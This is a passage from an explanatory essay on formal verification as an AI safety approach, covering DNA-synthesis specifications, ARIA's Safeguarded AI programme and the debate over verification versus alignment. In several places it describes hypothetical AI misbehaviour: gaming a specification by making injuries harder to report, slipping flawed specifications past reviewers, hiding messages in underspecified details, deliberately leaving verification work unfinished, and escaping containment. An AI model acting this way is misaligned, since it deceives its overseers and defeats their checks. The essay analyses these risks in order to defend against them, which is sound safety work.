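| Blacklist | The machine never makes a listed pathogen | Altered or new pathogens |
| Omohundro's whitelist | The machine makes only listed sequences | Whether the list is right, and what people can assemble from permitted pieces |
| Ammann's cell-entry test | The virus cannot enter a human cell, according to the model | Toxins, bacteria, and diseases of crops or animals |
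| Risk bound for any sequence | The risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, according to the model | Whether the model covers every way to cause harm |

The blacklist and the whitelist are feasible because the software only has to compare sequences, and AI can already write proofs about software. People would still have to make the biological judgements. A strict whitelist would delay research, since every new sequence would have to wait for the board's approval. Hatfield-Dodds asks how a specification could block unsafe work in a biology lab without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist. Ammann accepts that her test would reject some useful gene therapies, which have to get into cells to work, and that the modelling is too hard for now.

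All four proposals also need the physical hardware to match the hardware described in the proof, without swapped chips or hidden back doors. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. Their list of problems for future research includes proving that such hardware would catch every physically possible attack.

### Saying what people want

Even a perfect model would not tell the verifier which outcomes are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues have a scale for specifications too:

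| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges go by their intuitions |
| 2 | Text in ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal requirements for limited properties |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | Requirements that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formal requirements for comprehensive safety properties |
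| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want in any situation |

Most requirements that engineers verify today are at level 3, such as avoiding collisions or keeping out users without a password. A level 4 requirement might be that a car never hits a pedestrian, with a neural network used to identify pedestrians. The proof would then cover only the pedestrians that the network identifies correctly.

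People usually replace vague concepts like harm with something they can measure. This creates a risk described by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a specification says that recorded injuries must not rise, an AI could satisfy it by making injuries harder to report. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that can be satisfied completely, which should reduce the risk because the AI has no reason to keep pushing a measure further. But an AI that is also trying to do its task well may still choose a harmful plan that meets the specification, if that plan works best for the task.

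Learning the requirement from people's behaviour is difficult for a different reason, which is that the same behaviour can have different motives. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise or may be afraid of lifts, and no amount of data about their use of the stairs will show which. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that most sources of data leave this kind of ambiguity, even when the data is unlimited.

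AI can write formal requirements quickly, but those requirements may not match what people meant. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the AI formalises this as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. The missing condition is that the output contains the same items as the input. Ammann wants AI tools to look for such gaps by showing people surprising results that their specification allows. Anyone would reject the empty list, but people might not recognise a bad outcome in a power grid or a biology lab, where the harm might appear only later.

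Someone with experience of security proofs warned Goldhaber and Omohundro that, after decades of research, cryptographers still publish proofs that turn out to be wrong or to rest on a faulty definition of security. Those definitions are much simpler than a definition of harm. In response, Omohundro proposed starting with narrow protections for infrastructure and leaving the harder philosophical questions for later.

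Manipulation may be the hardest case. Ammann says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology. A critic challenged her to explain how anyone would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. If the model includes every possible reaction to a message, no message is provably safe, but if it excludes some reactions, someone has to show that no message could produce them.

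Ammann would avoid having to model psychology by requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it would have at most one bit of choice to influence anyone with. The same critic asked how much economically valuable work could meet this requirement.

She thinks the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that are not too chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She considers it unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates limit the method to closed domains when arguing that it is feasible, but call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. Ammann argues that securing the closed domains would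 make powerful AI less dangerous, because a rogue system, or a person misusing one, could attack fewer computers and power grids.

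## Should AI labour go to verification rather than to alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, while verification aims to limit what a system can do, whatever it pursues. The two compete for money, computing power and expert attention, and increasingly for the time of AI systems that can do both.

One practical argument for verification is that its results are easier to check. A proof checker can tell whether an AI's proof is valid, but people have to judge an AI's paper on alignment, and a misaligned AI might have written it to mislead them. However, the work that is easiest to check is not necessarily the work that safety needs most, and advocates of guaranteed safe AI disagree about how much depends on proofs.

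### Is proof necessary?

Omohundro gives proofs the largest role. He still defends the 2023 paper's claim that only safety methods that use proofs can work against powerful AI, because such AI will probably find every flaw. He blames poor software security on decades of "sloppy" engineering, and thinks an influential 1979 paper against program verification set computer science back by decades.

This argument assumes that the AI is looking for flaws to exploit. Alignment research aims to build AI that doesn't do this, so even if Omohundro is right about hostile AI, that doesn't show that labour should move from alignment to proofs.

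In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes outlawing AGI that lacks provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without figures on how many patients will suffer side effects. Under such a law, nobody could release AGI until somebody had produced a bound, so companies would have a commercial reason to pay for verification research.

The comparison with drugs supports requiring companies to quantify risk more than it supports requiring proofs. Drug companies get their figures by testing a sample of patients in clinical trials, and a law worded like Tegmark's minimum might accept a bound that came from testing. Trials work for drugs partly because a drug cannot recognise that it is being tested and behave better, so the case for requiring a proof rests on the fear that an AI could do this.

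Ammann makes the more limited claim that verification should be one part of a portfolio. She describes it as safety engineering for AI within a certain range of ability. At the lower end are systems that could greatly help people cause large-scale harm, copy themselves out of their developer's computers, or do AI research on their own. When she wrote, she thought the leading companies had no concrete plan for using such systems safely. At the upper end are systems that could discover new physics by computation alone. A proof about a world model built on known physics might not hold against them.

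Within this range, she wants to contain an AI and still get useful work out of it, without trying to change its goals. She also expects proofs to help rivals who do not trust each other. Two countries might agree to limit the computing power they use to train a model. Each could then prove it had kept to the limit without revealing anything else about the model, though they would also need hardware that neither side could tamper with. This is a reasonable case for funding some verification, but it doesn't establish how large a share verification should get.

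### Competitiveness and tool AI

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that produced the 2024 joint paper and was offered co-authorship. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that verified software cannot replace other work on AI safety. One of his two reasons is competitiveness, since people will keep using machine learning for the tasks it does best and somebody will still have to deal with the risks.

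His other objection is that "tool AI", meaning AI that answers questions but does not act, can be turned into an agent. Once a company releases such a tool, somebody can repeatedly ask it for the best action, written as commands for a robot, and run the commands.

Omohundro replies that nobody has to give up machine learning. In his view, an AI that accepts only formal specifications and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well as an AI with goals of its own. He agrees that a tool is easy to turn into an agent, and says this is why the infrastructure needs protection. Governments could regulate powerful AI if it ran only in trillion-dollar data centres, but given recent small models, he thinks even a phone might run something dangerous. His solution is the 2023 paper's proposal that devices themselves check for proofs.

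On this view, the robot would require a proof before each sensitive movement, no matter who wrote the loop. That would prevent an outsider from misusing the robot, but an owner could still buy or build one without a gatekeeper, so Omohundro's answer needs something like Tegmark's law to enforce it.

His answer on competitiveness is weaker, because for many tasks nobody can write a formal specification. A strict version of the idea is Ammann's rule that the AI must prove its answer is the only correct one. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview from mid-2026, Dalrymple estimates that tasks that could meet this rule generate roughly 5 to 12% of GDP. Even these would take careful preparation. To get a unique design for a face mask, people might have to rank some 50 criteria, starting with cost, weight and efficiency and ending with tiebreakers nobody cares about,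 such as the smoothest possible shape. Otherwise the AI could hide a message in details that the specification left open.

A looser rule that accepts any solution meeting the specification would cover more of the economy, but Dalrymple himself says 5 to 12% is far less than people could get from unrestricted AI. A company or country that followed the strict rule would give up most of the benefit while its rivals did not, which is close to Hatfield-Dodds's point.

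Some machine learning systems can be verified, though. Dalrymple expects a large, untrusted AI to produce small neural networks that each do one job, along with evidence that they do it safely. Ammann's programme is developing "neural certificates" for this purpose. The classic example of a certificate is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number, similar to its energy. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches its target, the system cannot drift away from that target.

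Suppose a controller halves a machine's distance x from its target at each step. The function x² then falls to a quarter of its value each time, which proves without simulation that the machine approaches the target from any starting point. For complicated systems nobody could write such a function by hand, but an AI can be trained to find one, and checking it is much easier than finding it. This could make it possible to prove similar results about a power-grid controller, but not about a general assistant, which has no single target to approach.

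### ARIA's programme

ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027, shows how one funder has divided its money between these kinds of work. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers.

The 2024 thesis had three technical areas (TAs), which ARIA has since renumbered:

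| Area in the 2024 thesis | Purpose | What happened | Name since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | ARIA expanded it | TA1, Tooling |
| TA2, Machine learning | Specialised AI that could use those tools | ARIA cancelled it | None |
| TA3, Applications | Demonstrations in real industries | ARIA moved it from physical systems to cybersecurity | TA2, Applications |

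"TA2" therefore means machine learning in older documents and applications in newer ones.

The applications area began with physical systems. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the area funded nine research teams. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

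ARIA first changed course in November 2025. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Shortly before applications closed for the main round of machine-learning funding, he told colleagues that he would probably select nobody, because he now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon without ARIA's help. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

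ARIA moved the £18m it had set aside for machine learning, nearly a third of the programme's budget, into tooling. That was more than the £14.2m it had offered earlier that year for building the software platform, listed in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

Events have largely supported the decision. Eleven months later, a general-purpose model wrote the proofs for 123 libraries that Smith describes, so a public agency would have gained little by training a specialised prover to compete with it.

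It is still unknown whether the tooling will prove a better investment. The plan includes better ways for people to inspect specifications, and a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so that thousands of AI agents can build on one another's work. In mid-2026 Dalrymple said the work so far had been mostly theory and he expected useful tools at the end of 2027, which is also when the programme ends.

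He also hopes that AI companies will train their models with these tools. A model can sometimes pass a set of tests without doing what the tests were meant to check, but cheating is much harder when it has to prove that its code is correct in every case. Such training would produce better verifiers, but it would probably also make the models more capable in general, so the benefit would not be purely to safety.

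The second change moved the applications from physical systems to cybersecurity. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to Ammann's programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems but let existing projects finish.

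By May 2026 Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, had replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become a technical advisor. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, the DARPA programme that produced the hack-resistant helicopter.

Ammann published a new thesis on 20 May, and ARIA has since put £22m into eight cybersecurity projects. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams have to build production-grade software and prove its key security properties, using AI for proofs that would otherwise be infeasible. In each eight-week sprint, an independent red team attacks the results.

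### Why Dalrymple changed his strategy

ARIA's announcement says only that Dalrymple decided to change roles. His own account, in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, explains why he no longer believes in the original strategy.

He says that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 was based on the premise that researchers would develop a safe way of using AI, and that international agreement would then require everyone with enough computing power to use it or an equivalent. In 2022 he estimated that the method would take five to ten years. He now thinks this is too late, because the method would need to be ready now to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

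He also considers the agreement out of reach. He cites reports of a Chinese effort to make advanced chips without machines from ASML, the Dutch company the industry depends on. He argues that even if the effort fails, the chance of it succeeding ruins the case for everyone slowing down together. He still thinks the United States and China could agree on narrower rules against misuse, such as giving only vetted organisations access to the most capable models.

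Ammann's thesis similarly concedes, in milder terms, that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely". This matters for guaranteed safe AI because a gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that have to pass through it. Without an agreement, the owners of the most dangerous systems may never install a gatekeeper. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, whether or not others adopt its methods.

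Dalrymple's new strategy relies on alignment. He thinks nobody can now prevent rogue AI, but he also expects many aligned AI systems. These could form a coalition against the rogue ones by using formal tools to build reliable software and prove things to one another. In January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

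If Dalrymple is right, more alignment research would add fairly little, and AI labour could go to proofs instead. Some alignment researchers also see little value in more alignment research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. But the article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Dalrymple previously designed a plan for using AI without trusting it, but his current plan requires most AI to be trustworthy. If the article is right, his coalition might not have the aligned members it needs.

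### Verification needs alignment too

In the 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that AI should be able to speed up formal methods without people trusting it blindly, but she also concedes that how much it can help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". She lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

AI also helps to write the world models and specifications, and a proof checker can't show that these are correct. People have to review them, and an AI that can predict what reviewers tend to miss could use this to get flawed ones approved.

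An AI can also do harm by doing less than it could. Suppose a water company asks a team of AI agents to verify 500 software components. The agents produce valid proofs for 488 and report that they could not prove the other 12 safe. Some failures are normal, so the company might install those 12 anyway. A proof checker can't show whether the agents tried their best on them or deliberately left a weakness in place, either on their own or because someone had tampered with them.

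A strict rule against installing anything unverified would solve part of this problem, but the agents could then stop a project just by failing to produce verified work. To get the full benefit of AI labour, people need AI that makes an honest effort and reports problems it was not asked about. Checkers reduce how much people have to trust an AI, but developing AI that behaves this way would still require alignment research.

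### Security work or a safety agenda?

ARIA's turn to cybersecurity rests on the idea that proofs favour defenders, which Ammann argues in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI models have found a bug in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed since 2003, and another in the OpenBSD operating system that had survived 27 years of careful auditing. The method was just a short script that prompted the model to read each file, find something exploitable and check that it worked.

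Attackers can run the same kind of script. Ammann thinks better bug-finding helps both sides about equally, except that defenders must then fix the bug and install the fix on old systems they can rarely shut down. Attackers can exploit the bug in the meantime. If a proof rules out a whole class of bugs, attackers have none of that kind to find, however good their models become.

Verified software also takes time to install. A power company that needs months to schedule a patch is unlikely to replace its control software faster because the new version has a proof. Until it does, attackers can search the old version for bugs, and trying to prove a program safe is a good way to find them. Defenders benefit only after installation, though the benefit should then last longer than that of a patch that fixes one vulnerability.

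For this reason Dalrymple's favoured demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that link power grids, water systems and air traffic control. It could protect old equipment without replacing it. In a call for proposals, Ammann likewise suggested components that operators can add to existing networks, and asked each team for a convincing plan to get its software adopted.

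Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be great, and that AI might make it affordable. But he says it is "not really an AI safety agenda", although it can be part of one. Others have replied that security and AI safety are hard to separate. Developers who want to contain an untrusted AI need a container it cannot break out of. They also need to stop other states from stealing their models, since even a well-aligned model could become dangerous if thieves retrained it. On this view, secure software is a precondition for several kinds of safety work, including work unrelated to guaranteed safe AI.

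Dalrymple goes further and says that most of what a rogue AI could attack at present is digital. For biological attacks, he would use verification to make defences trustworthy. For example, a highly automated factory could mass-produce protective masks, with a proof that its robots make masks and cannot make drones. This avoids the hardest modelling problem in the dispute over DNA synthesis, proving which genetic sequences are dangerous, but it still requires a reliable model of what the factory's robots can do.

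None of this covers an AI that already has permission to act. If a company lets an AI agent manage its bank accounts, the agent could empty them without exploiting a software flaw, because verified banking software would correctly carry out its instructions. The company could limit the size of each payment and prove that the software enforces the limit, but for payments below it, the company would still depend on the agent trying to do what the company intended.
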